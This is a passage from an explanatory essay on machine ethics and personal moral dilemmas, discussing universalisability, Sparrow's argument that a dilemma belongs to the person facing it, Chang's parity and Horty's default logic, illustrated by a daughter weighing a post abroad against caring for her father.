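# Machine ethics and personal, context-dependent moral dilemmas

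## What makes a dilemma personal, and what machine ethics tries to build

Machine ethics is the study and building of machines that take moral considerations into account in their own decisions. Much of its early literature concerned machines that might injure people, such as driverless trains and cars. Everyday moral problems more often involve a parent, a partner, a friend or a promise. Philosophers usually define a moral dilemma as a situation in which someone has moral reasons to do each of two things but cannot do both. A dilemma is personal when its answer depends on the relationships, history and commitments of the person facing it.

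Suppose a woman's firm offers her a three-year post abroad. She is forty-five, and her father, an eighty-year-old widower, has needed someone to check on him every day since he fell last winter. Anyone she asks for advice will want to know more before answering. Does her brother live nearby, and would he help? Would the new salary pay for a good carer? Did she promise her mother that she would look after him? Was he a loving father or a violent one? Has she already turned down two such posts for his sake? Even a friend who knew all this might hesitate to tell her what to do, because the answer seems to depend partly on what her work means to her and what sort of daughter she is prepared to be.

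### Three claims about changing answers

People often say that a case like this has no general answer. This can mean three things, and each poses a problem for a different kind of machine.

Context-dependence is the claim that the right answer changes when the facts change. She may go if the brother lives next door and is glad to help, but perhaps she should not if he lives on another continent. Hardly anyone denies this, and it is compatible with strict rules because rules can include conditions. A machine with one fixed response cannot adapt to such changes, and any machine is limited if it lacks the relevant facts, such as a program that has the flight times and the salary but no record of a brother.

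Holism of reasons holds that a single fact that counts for an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humor can be a reason to make it, a reason to keep quiet, or no reason at all. Suppose the father says "go, and don't think about me". His words free her to go if he is a man who speaks his mind, but they may be a reason to stay if he has hidden every illness for years.

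Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher who has done most to defend holism, calls the opposing view atomism. Atomism holds that a reason in one context counts the same way in every other, which makes it easy to program. A designer gives "the father consents" a weight of plus three, does the same for every other fact, and adds up the weights for each option. The father's consent then favours leaving in every case. Choosing a different number doesn't fix this, because the program has no way for one fact to change how another counts. The designer can add exceptions by hand, but exceptions to exceptions are also common, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Holism claims only that a consideration can count differently in different cases, so some considerations may in fact count the same way in every case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. It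 also presupposes that the same considerations recur from case to case, and a machine that learns from past cases depends on that recurrence.

Person-dependence is the claim that the right answer, or how far it binds someone, may differ between two people in outwardly the same situation. On this view, if a second woman had the same offer, the same promise, a brother just as far away and a father just as frail, it might be right for one woman to go and the other to stay. Defenders of universalisability, among them the philosopher R. M. Hare, hold that what is right for one person is right for anyone in relevantly similar circumstances. They can reply that if the answers differ, the women must differ too, perhaps because one lives for her work and the other does not. Once that fact is added to the description, person-dependence becomes context-dependence with a longer list of facts. Most moral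 philosophers accept a related thesis called supervenience, which holds that there can be no moral difference without some non-moral difference.

Person-dependence has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the machine needs facts about the person as well as the situation. A machine that gives every user the same verdict will fail, even if its makers trained it on the average judgement of thousands of people, but giving it a record of each user's values might fix the problem. On the strong reading, even all the facts about the woman might not settle the matter, because her own act of deciding is part of what makes the answer right for her.

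A case is not person-dependent just because a reason in it refers to the person who has it. The woman has a reason to help that a passer-by lacks, because the man is her father. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative. *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent Neutral Relative Distinction* gives the example of an egoist who has reason to eat healthily because he himself will benefit, and the same is true of any egoist. Similarly, "look after your own parents" refers to each person's own parents but still applies to everybody, and a programmer can write it down.

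### "Personal" dilemmas in moral psychology

Psychologists use "personal" in a different sense when they describe dilemmas. In the Trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the Footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger into the trolley's path. The psychologist Joshua Greene compared brain activity while people judged such cases. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* (Kahane and Shackel, 2010) sets out the three criteria he used to classify a moral violation as personal. The violation must be likely to cause serious bodily harm, the harm must fall on a particular person or group, and it must not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. Footbridge meets all three criteria, while Trolley fails the last.

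One of Greene's personal dilemmas is whether a young architect may push a hated boss off a building to be rid of him. This sets self-interest against a plain duty, and few people would call it a dilemma. Kahane and Shackel had five moral philosophers classify the whole set of scenarios, and fewer than half of the personal ones set good consequences against a duty, as the research required. Later definitions focused even more on physical violence. *Moral judgment reloaded* describes how they first required bodily contact between aggressor and victim, and then force from the agent's own muscles, which excludes guns and levers. By these standards, shoving a stranger off a bridge is personal but the daughter's choice is not, so this research's findings about "personal dilemmas" are about harm at close quarters.

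### What machine ethics builds

*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) distinguishes machine ethics, which deals with what machines do, from computer ethics, which deals with what people do with their computers. Allen and colleagues argue that the field is needed because hundreds of people contribute to a modern system and often nobody can predict how it will act in a new situation. Its designers therefore cannot settle every moral question beforehand, and the system needs some capacity to assess its own options. But engineers work best from a clear specification, and moral behaviour has none. A good chess computer wins games, but Allen and colleagues leave open whether a good household robot should rush to help a stranger while its owner's errands wait, and whether the owner should be able to choose the setting.

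The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorts machines by how much of morality they contain:

- An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one.
- An implicit ethical agent carries moral considerations in its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine checks the account and pays out the right sum.
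- An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes moral information about many kinds of situation, and works out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent makes such judgements too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, meaning mental states that are about something. Normal adult humans are the main example.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. An implicit agent responds automatically in fixed situations, while an explicit agent applies general principles to the particular case. The classification is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

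Moor recommends that the field aim for explicit agents, since machines may never be full agents and implicit ones are too modest a goal. Other writers use broader terms, such as "artificial moral agent" for a machine that represents morally relevant information and chooses among actions by moral criteria. Writers who call it a "functional moral agent" mean that it processes moral information, and do not assume that it is conscious, has free will or bears responsibility.

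Moor uses chess to argue that a machine could do ethics without consciousness. A chess program has no awareness, but it plays well because it receives the right information and processes it well. The comparison holds for much of morality but is weakest for personal dilemmas. The rules of chess define winning the same way for every player, but on the strong reading of person-dependence, nothing similar determines the right choice for the daughter. Moor thought the most serious objection was that computers lacked common-sense knowledge, but large language models have since made that objection much weaker.

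Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005) gave the field its usual names for three ways of building such a machine. In top-down design, programmers write a moral theory or a set of rules into the software, and the program derives a verdict on each case. In bottom-up design, the program learns moral distinctions from examples or through simulated evolution. Hybrid design starts with a framework of values and adjusts it to particular cases through learning.

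Holism is hardest for top-down designs to handle, because someone has to state in advance how each fact changes the force of the others. A bottom-up system can learn such interactions from examples, but people may be unable to reconstruct how it reached a verdict. Person-dependence is a problem for all three designs. A rule book and a trained model will both give the two women the same answer unless someone supplies the facts that distinguish them.

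### Why trolley cases are poor tests

A popular way to test whether a moral machine works has been to see how it resolves a dilemma. The best-known dilemmas come from the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game about driverless cars in unavoidable accidents. Players chose between two outcomes, such as sparing passengers or pedestrians, or the young or the old, and the game collected nearly 40 million data points. Three of its researchers then helped propose a system that would automate such decisions by aggregating people's votes.

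In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that using moral dilemmas as benchmarks misuses the thought experiment. A benchmark in machine learning is a dataset plus a metric for scoring performance on it. Here the dataset is a survey, so a high score shows only that the program agrees with people on average. Dilemmas have no right answer by design, so they can't provide correct answers to score a program against. Philosophers devised them to learn which features of a case affect our intuitions, by varying the case until the intuitions change. Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley case in 1967, was writing about abortion, and the trolley let her readers think about the structure of the problem without relying on their settled views about abortion.

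An opponent may reply that there are no moral facts beyond what people accept, so a survey is the best measure available. LaCroix grants the point but calls it irrelevant, because researchers tend to present the sociological result as a moral one. This criticism is strong against any benchmark that reports a single score for ethics. It does not apply to testers who change one fact in a case and record whether the machine's answer changes, which is close to what philosophers do with dilemmas.

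The trolley problem is also a poor model for personal dilemmas because the people on the tracks are strangers. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) criticise much of moral psychology for studying decisions about "raceless, genderless strangers", a phrase they take from earlier work. They analysed 369,161 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask other users whether they were in the wrong. About 80% of the posts mentioned an identifiable relationship, such as a mother or a boyfriend. The most common of their 29 types of dilemma was doing something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of, which appeared in 44.2% of posts. Failing to do what the other person wants or expects, which is the daughter's worry, appeared in 24.0%.

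Reddit's users are younger than the general population, so the researchers also asked a census-matched sample of 510 Americans for dilemmas of their own. Unintended harm was the most common type in that group. The frequencies of the 29 types still correlated at 0.73 with those on Reddit, and three of the four most common types again concerned what people in a relationship owe each other.

The verdicts in this study also support LaCroix's complaint about averages. Failing to do what a relative or partner expects drew the least condemnation of any type, with 23.6% of verdicts negative, compared with 31% across all posts. Outsiders are lenient about something that troubles people a good deal. Their leniency may comfort the daughter, but she can't infer from it what she owes her father.

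Trolley cases also allow only two options. The woman, however, could ask for one year abroad instead of three, hire a carer, take her father with her, or persuade her brother to move back. Much of the work in a personal dilemma is finding an option that at least partly honors both claims, and a test that offers only two choices cannot measure that work.

### Four things a machine might do with a dilemma

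A machine might detect a dilemma, advise someone on it, decide it for them, or face one of its own. Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at another.

In practice, a program must first detect that there is a moral conflict. Suppose the woman tells an assistant program to book a one-way flight and cancel her Sunday visits to her father. If the program treats these as two errands, it has missed the conflict, much like the driverless trains that Allen and colleagues call "ethically oblivious" because they have no representation of whom they might hit. To detect the conflict, the program needs enough information about the situation and some way to tell which facts matter, but it doesn't need to reach a verdict.

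An adviser goes further by asking about the brother and the promise, setting out the reasons for each course and perhaps recommending one, but the woman still decides. Moor counts computer advisers among ethical robots and proposes judging a machine's competence mainly by its justifications, since people disagree too much about ethics for agreement to be a good measure. That standard suits personal dilemmas better than a survey does, because an adviser can give good reasons even when there is no agreed answer.

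A machine needs more than competence to decide for someone. Moor imagines a robot perfectly able to choose a person's next meal, and remarks that she would probably, and justifiably, prefer to choose for herself. The same concern applies to care robots that might overrule the people they look after. Moor does see a case for machine deciders where human ones are biased or incompetent, as in distributing aid after Hurricane Katrina. The argument for handing a decision to a machine is strongest where the dilemma is least personal. A relief coordinator should treat all the victims as strangers with equal claims, but a daughter who gave her father no more weight than any other man of eighty would have misunderstood her situation.

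Being able to choose in a dilemma is different from facing the dilemma as one's own. A functional moral agent could make the household robot's choice between a stranger and its owner's errands. But the robot has made no promise it might regret breaking, and its owner can change the setting tomorrow, while the daughter will have to live with having gone or stayed. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a dilemma belongs to the person facing it because they must live with their choice in this way, and that machines therefore cannot face a dilemma as their own.

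## The argument that a dilemma belongs to the person who faces it

Sparrow's argument is part of a long-running dispute about whether a moral judgement on one person holds for everybody in the same position. If it does, an outsider with enough facts, possibly a machine, could in principle work out the answer to a personal dilemma. If some judgements hold only for the person who makes them, there may be no answer for an outsider to find.

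### What universalisability requires

Immanuel Kant gave the idea its classic form in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A maxim is the rule on which a person acts, and Kant held that we should act only on maxims that we could will to be universal laws. One of his examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the man cannot will that everyone follow his maxim and still rely on it himself.

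Hare's claim, developed in the 1950s and 1960s, is about the logic of words such as "ought". Lemasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, quotes a definition according to which anyone who makes a moral judgement is logically committed to judging the same way about anything exactly like the original case or like it in the relevant respects. Someone who judges two similar cases differently must either accept that some principle separates them or admit that these are not moral judgements. Bennett (1960), in *Moral Argument*, states the thesis as a condition on the speaker, who must accept some universal principle that, together with the non-moral facts, entails the judgement.

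Hare illustrates this with a man who has lent money to one person and borrowed from another, in a country where creditors may have debtors imprisoned. If he says that he ought to imprison his debtor, he commits himself to saying that his own creditor ought to imprison him. He can avoid this by finding a difference between the two cases that he would still accept if it counted against him. A "fanatic" who thinks that all debtors, himself included, belong in prison can accept both judgements without contradiction. Hare's thesis therefore rules out certain combinations of judgements but does not determine which judgement to make.

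A universal principle can be detailed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* credits Hare with separating two distinctions that Kant had confused. A principle is universal if it refers to no particular individual, and it is general if it covers a wide class of acts. "Always give true evidence on oath" is less general than "always tell the truth", but both are universal. A principle about the daughter with the job offer could include many details about fathers, brothers and promises and still be universal, as long as it would apply to any other woman who fitted the description.

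Universalising can also demand more than this. Meilaender (1980), in *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me?*, borrows a three-stage scale from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. At the lowest stage, we may not treat two people differently merely because they are different people. The second stage requires us to imagine ourselves in the other person's place, and the third requires us to imagine having that person's preferences and ideals as well. Meilaender thinks that only the lowest stage could plausibly be part of the logic of moral language. The best-known counterexamples target this stage.

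### Sartre, Winch and Williams

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) describes a pupil who asked him for advice during the German occupation of France. The pupil's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the young man badly wanted to avenge him. His father was inclined to collaborate. His mother lived alone with him, and he was her only consolation. He could stay with her, which was sure to help one person, or try to reach England and join the Free French Forces. Joining them would serve a far larger cause, but he might end up stuck in a Spanish camp or filling in forms in an office.

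Sartre considers the guides that the pupil might have consulted. Under Christian teaching he should love his neighbour, but that did not settle whether to put the patriot or the mother first. Kant's rule against using people merely as means did not settle it either, since he risked treating those who fought on his behalf as means if he stayed, and his mother as one if he left. The pupil thought of following whichever feeling was stronger. Sartre objects that he could prove he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying, so he could not appeal to that love beforehand to justify the choice. Nor could an adviser take the decision away from him. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose", and argues that anyone who picks a priest from the Resistance already knows roughly what the priest will recommend.

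The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre used this case against Hare in 1957. In his reading, the student might decide that he ought to go while accepting that somebody else in the same position could stay without blame. MacIntyre also imagined a pacifist who thinks that he himself ought not to fight but has no standing to criticise responsible people who do. The philosopher Don Locke replied that this confuses judging an act wrong with blaming the person who does it, since the student may think that his friend Louis acts wrongly by staying and still not blame him. Lemasters also defends Hare, arguing that MacIntyre never attacks Hare's premise that moral judgements rest on features of the case.

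Sartre offers MacIntyre awkward support, because he says in the same lecture that whoever chooses for himself chooses for all mankind, so that a man who marries commits humanity to monogamy. The student's case is better evidence that general principles can fail to determine a decision, and that a person's feelings may not be settled enough to determine it either. A machine that consulted the student's principles and measured his feelings would have been as unable to decide as he was.

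Peter Winch made a more direct attack in "The Universalizability of Moral Judgements" (1965). He took his example from Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, which is set on a British warship in 1797, shortly after two naval mutinies. The master-at-arms, Claggart, falsely accuses the young sailor Billy of plotting another mutiny. Billy's stammer stops him from answering, so he strikes Claggart, and the blow kills him. Captain Vere believes that Billy is innocent before God, but naval law requires death for the act. Vere decides that his duty is to the law, and Billy is hanged.

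Winch concluded that in Vere's place he would have found it morally impossible to condemn such a man, but he did not conclude that Vere had acted wrongly. On his account, two people can take the same conflicting demands equally seriously, reach opposite decisions, and each be right about what he himself must do. Winch limited the claim to people's judgements about their own conduct in conflicts like this one, so it does not justify a captain who hangs a sailor out of spite. He also thought that deciding in such a case is a way of finding out what is right for oneself.

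A defender of Hare can accept almost all of this. Vere and Winch differ in character, and a principle can mention character, as in "anyone who finds it morally impossible to condemn an innocent man ought not to condemn him." This principle is universal because it refers to no particular person. But a captain may learn that it applies to him only by trying to decide. Alweiss (2003) makes a different objection in *On Moral Dilemmas*, that Winch's examples show only that dilemmas arise where moral theory fails to provide an answer, not that moral issues have a force independent of theory.

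Meilaender proposes a compromise that divides morality into basic duties, which bind everyone, and what he calls vocations, the choices by which people settle what kind of person to be. Captain Oates, the explorer who walked out of his tent to die in the Antarctic, might have thought that he ought to go without thinking that anyone else in his position would be blameworthy for staying. Had he killed his companions to make his food last, we would condemn him without asking about the way of life he had chosen. Similarly, someone who could have been a good doctor may run a catering business instead, and a sick neighbour has no complaint against him. But he may not walk past a child playing in traffic, because ignoring a need so close at hand would help make him indifferent to other people.

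This division suits the daughter's case. She must not leave her father lying on the floor, however much her work means to her, and a machine can check this without knowing her well. Whether she should give up the post to be near him looks more like a question of vocation, though people will disagree about where duty to a parent ends.

Bernard Williams's objection in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976) concerns the thoughts behind an action. He discusses a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist may want to justify saving her by adding that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams says that a man who reasoned this way would have "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the thought that she was his wife would be enough.

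Williams's case does not refute universalisability, because every husband may save his own wife, and a programmer can write down that agent-relative reason. Hare could also reply that people should usually act on trained intuitions and keep principles for calmer moments. The objection is more troubling for a machine that gives advice. Even if its verdict were right and its principle sound, a man who waited for the advice before moving would still have failed his wife. In some personal cases, then, needing to consult anyone counts against the person, however good the machine is.

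### Gaita's contrast and Sparrow's three cases

The Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita is concerned more with whose problem a dilemma is than with whether two people may reach different right answers. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) builds on Gaita's contrast between moral and scientific questions. It does not matter who answers a scientific question, since anyone with the same expertise could do as well, and a correct answer is just as correct from someone who has never been right before. Moral questions are objective too, in that approving of a decision does not make it right. But a moral problem always belongs to a particular person, who cannot pass it to a more competent colleague.

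Gaita also thinks we assess moral reasoning differently from scientific reasoning. If sentimentality causes a chemist to misread a result, the mistake is the misreading. But when a son thinks sentimentally about his dying father, the sentimentality is itself a way of being wrong, and thinking with compassion is a way of getting things right. On this view, we cannot fully judge his decision without looking at how he reached it.

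Sparrow develops the contrast through three cases. In one, Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has argued all his life for doing what is best for the greatest number, though he often favoured his own family. He left no instructions, and Adam is his only child. If the doctors stop treating him, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue treatment, he will probably live another decade with a reduced quality of life. Adam loves his father and does not know what to do. A friend tells him about an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with professional ethicists, that reproduces the advice a panel of experts would give. Adam does what it suggests and sleeps easily that night.

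Brian wants to know what it would cost to pay off a mortgage, but he struggles with compound interest. An accountant friend recommends an app, and Brian uses its results to plan his loan. Charles's car makes a funny noise and sometimes won't start. An engineer at a reliable garage tells him what is wrong, and Charles acts on the advice without further thought.

Sparrow expects readers to find nothing wrong with Brian or Charles and to see Adam as a caricature of someone thinking morally. If the advice turns out to be bad, Brian and Charles can tell themselves that they chose sensibly on the information they had. Adam has no such comfort, because any remorse he feels will be about his own decision and not about the app's deliberations. The argument from the cases to the conclusion runs roughly as follows:

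1. In mathematics or engineering, whatever counts as a consideration for one person counts for anyone else, so another person can make the decision.
2. A moral dilemma is a dilemma for a particular person, who remains responsible for the decision however much advice he takes.
3. Adam may therefore seek advice, but neither an app nor anybody else can make his decision for him.
4. The weight of moral advice depends on the life and character of whoever gives it, and a machine has no life of the right kind.
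5. No decision that a machine makes is a decision for the machine, because we cannot make sense of its feeling remorse.
6. Machines therefore cannot be moral or act morally, and the dilemmas they seem to face belong to their designers and users.

The claims about moral authority and remorse in steps 4 and 5 need separate treatment. Steps 1 to 3 contain the argument from ownership.

### How far ownership goes

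The three cases differ in more than their subject matter. Brian's app works out a sum and Brian still decides whether to borrow, whereas Adam's app chooses the action. A fair counterpart to Brian's app would estimate Zack's chances of living another ten years, and Sparrow has no objection to Adam's asking about such facts. Charles is closer to Adam because he simply does what the engineer recommends. But if he drove a school bus and the engineer thought the brakes would probably last another month, Charles would seem careless if he gave the matter no further thought.

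Sparrow answers that every practical decision involves a technical judgement, which anybody could make, and a moral responsibility, which stays with a particular person. That seems right, but it means that problems don't divide cleanly into moral and technical ones. The bus driver's problem has a moral part, and Adam's has a large technical part, which includes the prognosis and the number of people the organs could save. A machine can work on the technical part of either problem without taking over the moral responsibility of the person who faces it.

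Adam's case also shows that people make grave decisions for one another, since Adam is deciding for Zack. If Adam could not bear to choose and asked an aunt to do it, she would face a dilemma of her own and might regret her choice for years, and Adam would still be responsible for having asked her. But if Sparrow is right that nothing is a decision for a machine, handing the choice to an app leaves Adam as the only person facing it, whether he admits this or not.

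None of this implies that an app would give Adam a bad answer. Sparrow does not say that two people in Adam's position could decide differently and be equally right, so he is not committed to Winch's view. If there is one right answer for anyone in Adam's place, the fact that the dilemma is Adam's does not by itself stop a machine from finding it. A friend may know what apology a man owes his wife but can't make it for him. To show that a machine cannot work out what Adam should do, Sparrow would also have to claim that there is some part of the answer that no outsider can know.

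He comes close to this when he says that a person's character and life history can be part of an account of the dilemma. How we respond to a dilemma may reveal us in a new light and change our relations with the people around us, which may in turn change the dilemma. Two sons in the same outward circumstances might therefore face different dilemmas. Suppose one of them notices, while talking to the doctors, that part of him wants his father gone. Unlike the other son, he now has to ask whether his concern for the three patients is sincere.

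### Whether the missing part is information

Hare can add the son's ambivalence and history to the description of the case, as with the two women offered the post abroad. The machine's problem is then a lack of information. The app in Sparrow's story fails because its makers trained it on ethicists and it knows little about Adam. A system that learned his values and history might do better.

Locke thought that this defence made universalisability trivial. If any difference between people can count as relevant, the thesis means only that cases are alike unless they differ. He imagined a man named Nimrod Q. Poindexter who claims the right to rule because everyone with that name ought to rule. To dismiss the name as irrelevant, we need a moral view about what matters, and logic does not supply one. Lemasters replies that Hare meant only to test whether people will stand by their principles when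 they imagine being the person affected, not to guarantee agreement or good judgements.

The objection matters in practice to engineers because a principle detailed enough to fit one daughter may fit nobody else in a machine's training data. Hare's logic implies that an exact counterpart of her would get the same answer, but there is no such person whose decision the machine could look up. The machine has to get the facts from her, and it still needs a way to tell which ones matter.

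The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a reason to think that even complete information may not settle a choice. People usually assume that when we compare two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Chang argues for a fourth relation, being "on a par". In one of her examples, someone is choosing between jobs as an investment banker and a graphic artist, and neither seems better. If the jobs were exactly equal in value, adding 500 dollars a month to the banker's salary would make banking the better choice. Often the extra money doesn't settle the choice, so the jobs were not equal. They are still comparable, since a bad enough artist's job would clearly be worse than the banking job.

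When options are on a par, the reasons supplied by the world do not settle which to choose. Chang holds that a person can then commit herself to one option, and that her commitment gives her a new reason to pursue it. The daughter might commit herself to looking after her father, which would give her more reason to stay than she had before. Another woman with an identical past might commit herself to the work abroad and have more reason to go. Nobody could have worked out either answer from the earlier facts, because the deciding reason did not yet exist.

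This is a more careful version of what Sartre told his pupil. Sartre held that no values exist before people choose them, which makes it hard to see how anyone could choose badly. Chang holds that ordinary reasons come first, and that commitment matters only where those reasons leave the options on a par. The daughter can't make it right to leave her father without food by committing herself to her career.

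Some philosophers explain the same examples without parity. The word "better" may have no sharp boundary in such cases, or the options may not be comparable at all. It could also be that the banker's job is better, or worse, and the chooser doesn't know which. The problem would then be missing information again. The test with the extra salary cannot rule this out, because an extra 500 dollars would also not change the mind of someone who is very unsure which of two jobs is better.

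Hare could universalise Chang's conclusion by saying that anyone who has committed herself to one of two options on a par has more reason to take that option. This principle applies to both women, but a machine cannot use it until they have committed themselves, because it depends on that commitment. The machine could perhaps predict the commitment from the daughter's past behaviour, but even a correct prediction would not give her the reason that the commitment gives her.

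If Chang is right, the machine can still do a good deal. It can work out which options are clearly worse, and it can test for parity by making one option slightly better and checking whether the woman's preference changes. It might find that two years abroad with monthly visits is better than both plans she was considering. If the remaining options are on a par, the correct result is that the reasons do not settle the choice, so a machine that reports a winner is mistaken.

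### Gogoshin's Hal

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies to Sparrow by changing the story about Adam. In the new version, Adam has long used an AI called Hal, which has observed him so closely that it can predict most of his choices and how he will feel about moral matters. Adam is terribly distressed over his father and can't decide, and little time is left. He considers flipping a coin, but that seems flippant. He then considers asking somebody, but realises that nobody knew his father better than he did. When he asks himself who knows him best, Hal offers to help.

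Adam accepts, knowing that no answer is perfect and that he will have to live with the outcome. Gogoshin thinks that this version does not invite moral criticism, and that the responsibility stays with Adam, as it would if he had asked a human being. Sparrow would agree about the responsibility. Gogoshin also observes that if good answers to dilemmas depend on the history and concerns of the people involved, then human advisers face the same difficulty as machines. A panel of eminent ethicists who had never met Adam would know no more about him than the app does.

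The changed case shows that consulting a machine about a moral dilemma need not be shallow. It is less clear why the second Adam seems better than the first, because Gogoshin changes several things at once. Hal knows Adam, unlike the app, but the second Adam has also struggled with the decision, is short of time, has no suitable person to ask and doesn't pretend that the choice is Hal's. If he had Hal but obeyed it at once and slept easily, he would probably look as foolish as the first Adam. If he used Sparrow's app after days of thought, as one opinion among others, he would seem much less foolish. Our reaction seems to depend more on how Adam behaves than on how much the machine knows about him.

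Hal's knowledge also has a limit that better data would not remove. Gogoshin writes that Hal is well placed to predict what Adam should do, given its analysis of his values, character and history, but its demonstrated skill is in predicting what he will do, which may be different. Adam might have avoided every painful conversation for twenty years, and Hal might correctly predict that he will keep his father on life support to avoid one more. Even if the prediction is correct, avoiding a conversation may be a bad reason for the decision. Gogoshin accepts that Hal may have no values of its own against which to measure Adam's, and that it can at most help him reach the decision that best reflects his.

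Such help could still be very useful. Hal might remind Adam that Zack had often put his family first, despite what he taught about the greatest number. If the two options are on a par for Adam, however, his values do not yet favour either one. Hal could tell him so, or tell him which one he is likely to choose. Adam would still have to make the choice his own, and he might do so by rejecting the prediction.

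### Taking over a decision and reasoning about it

According to the argument from ownership, Adam can't hand the decision about his father over to Hal. He can ask Hal for facts, arguments or even a recommendation, but if he follows the recommendation, he has still made the decision himself. This is true however accurate Hal is, and it would also be true of a human adviser. A designer who tells users that a system will make such decisions for them is therefore promising something the system can't do.

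Even if the decision is Adam's to make, it can have better and worse answers, and a machine might reason well about them. An outsider may even see them more clearly than he does. Winch and Chang give grounds to doubt that every case has an answer before the person decides, but only for conflicts where serious people can disagree or where the reasons do not settle the choice. Much of a personal dilemma is not open to this doubt, including the facts, the duties that would bind anyone and the options that nobody should take.

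Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, complains that critics of machine ethics, Sparrow among them, do not always make clear whether they are denying that a machine could be a full moral agent or that it could be functionally moral. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, explain the denial of full agency as the claim that machines can never be morally responsible for the consequences of their outputs. A machine could lack that responsibility and still notice that Adam has forgotten to ask what his father would have wanted.

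## Whether reasons that change with context can be written down or learned

To help Adam or the daughter with the job offer, a machine has to work out how each fact bears on the decision. If holism is true, it can't do this by looking up a fixed weight for every fact. Dancy goes further and concludes that moral judgement does not depend on principles at all. Philosophers and programmers have both found ways to avoid that conclusion.

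### From holism to particularism

One of Dancy's examples of holism concerns belief. If something looks red to a woman, she normally has a reason to believe that it is red. But if she knows she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. A man who has borrowed a book normally has a reason to return it to the lender. If he discovers that the lender stole it from a library, Dancy holds that he no longer has any reason to return it to the lender, not even a weak one that other reasons outweigh.

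Dancy also separates reasons from the background facts that allow them to be reasons. If someone has promised to do something, the promise is a reason to do it. The fact that nobody forced her to promise is not a further reason, but without it the promise would not be a reason. Philosophers call such a fact an enabler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other roles context can play. A defeater removes the force a reason would otherwise have. For example, the fact that a remark is funny is no reason to make it if the remark is also offensive. Intensifiers make a reason stronger, and attenuators make it weaker.

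Dancy argues from holism to particularism, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on general moral principles. People usually take a principle such as "lying is wrong" to mean that being a lie always counts against an action. If any reason can lose its force or count the opposite way, no such principle is guaranteed to be true. Competent people must then rely on something else, which Dancy describes as an ability to discern what matters when it matters.

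Holism does not by itself rule out principles, because the way reasons change with context might follow a pattern. On one reading of Kant, making someone happy counts in favour of an action if the happiness is compatible with the moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise. This view is holistic but still has a definite principle. Dancy replies that any principles that fit a holistic morality would be "cosmic accidents". His opponents answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were simply being a pleasure free of malice, it would be no accident that malicious pleasures never count.

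Particularists deny that any finite formula could take all the reasons in a case and return the right action. The philosopher Selim Berker argues that they therefore can't explain what it means for a fact to "count in favour" of an action. Programmers face a practical version of this problem, because a machine that weighs reasons must have some finite procedure for combining them, even if nobody can put that procedure into words.

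Dancy also denies that we need principles to rely on one another. A review of his 2004 book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts two well-behaved people. Gerry is predictable because he accepts a set of moral principles, and Patty because she reliably assesses the relevant reasons. Most of us trust plenty of people like Patty. But a buyer could read the principles of a machine built like Gerry before switching it on, and would need another way to tell whether a machine was like Patty.

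### A promise, an illness and a ranking

John Horty's philosophy paper *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) shows in detail how changing reasons can follow stated principles. It uses default logic, in which conclusions hold unless something interferes. A new fact can therefore remove a conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary deductive logic. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, then withdraw this conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin.

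A default has the form "if X, then normally Y". When X is true, it triggers the default and becomes a reason for Y. One triggered default defeats another if it ranks higher and its conclusion rules out the other's. The program draws the conclusions of the triggered defaults that nothing defeats, as long as those conclusions are consistent.

Suppose that Nadia has promised her friend Tom to come to the opening of his first exhibition on Friday evening. That afternoon her mother suddenly falls ill in another city. A programmer might enter the case like this:

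- Facts: Nadia promised Tom that she would come. Her mother is suddenly ill. Nadia can't be in both places tonight.
- Default 1: if Nadia promised Tom that she would come, she goes to Tom.
- Default 2: if her mother is suddenly ill, she goes to her mother.
- Ranking: default 2 ranks above default 1.

The facts trigger both defaults, so Nadia has a reason to go to Tom and a reason to go to her mother, but she can't do both. Default 2 ranks higher, so it defeats default 1. Nothing defeats default 2, so the program outputs that Nadia should go to her mother. Her promise is still a reason, which helps explain why she owes Tom a phone call.

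If the programmer leaves out the ranking, neither default defeats the other. The logic then permits two conclusions, that she goes to Tom or that she goes to her mother, and gives no reason to choose between them. A program can report this as an unresolved conflict, which would be correct if the two options were on a par.

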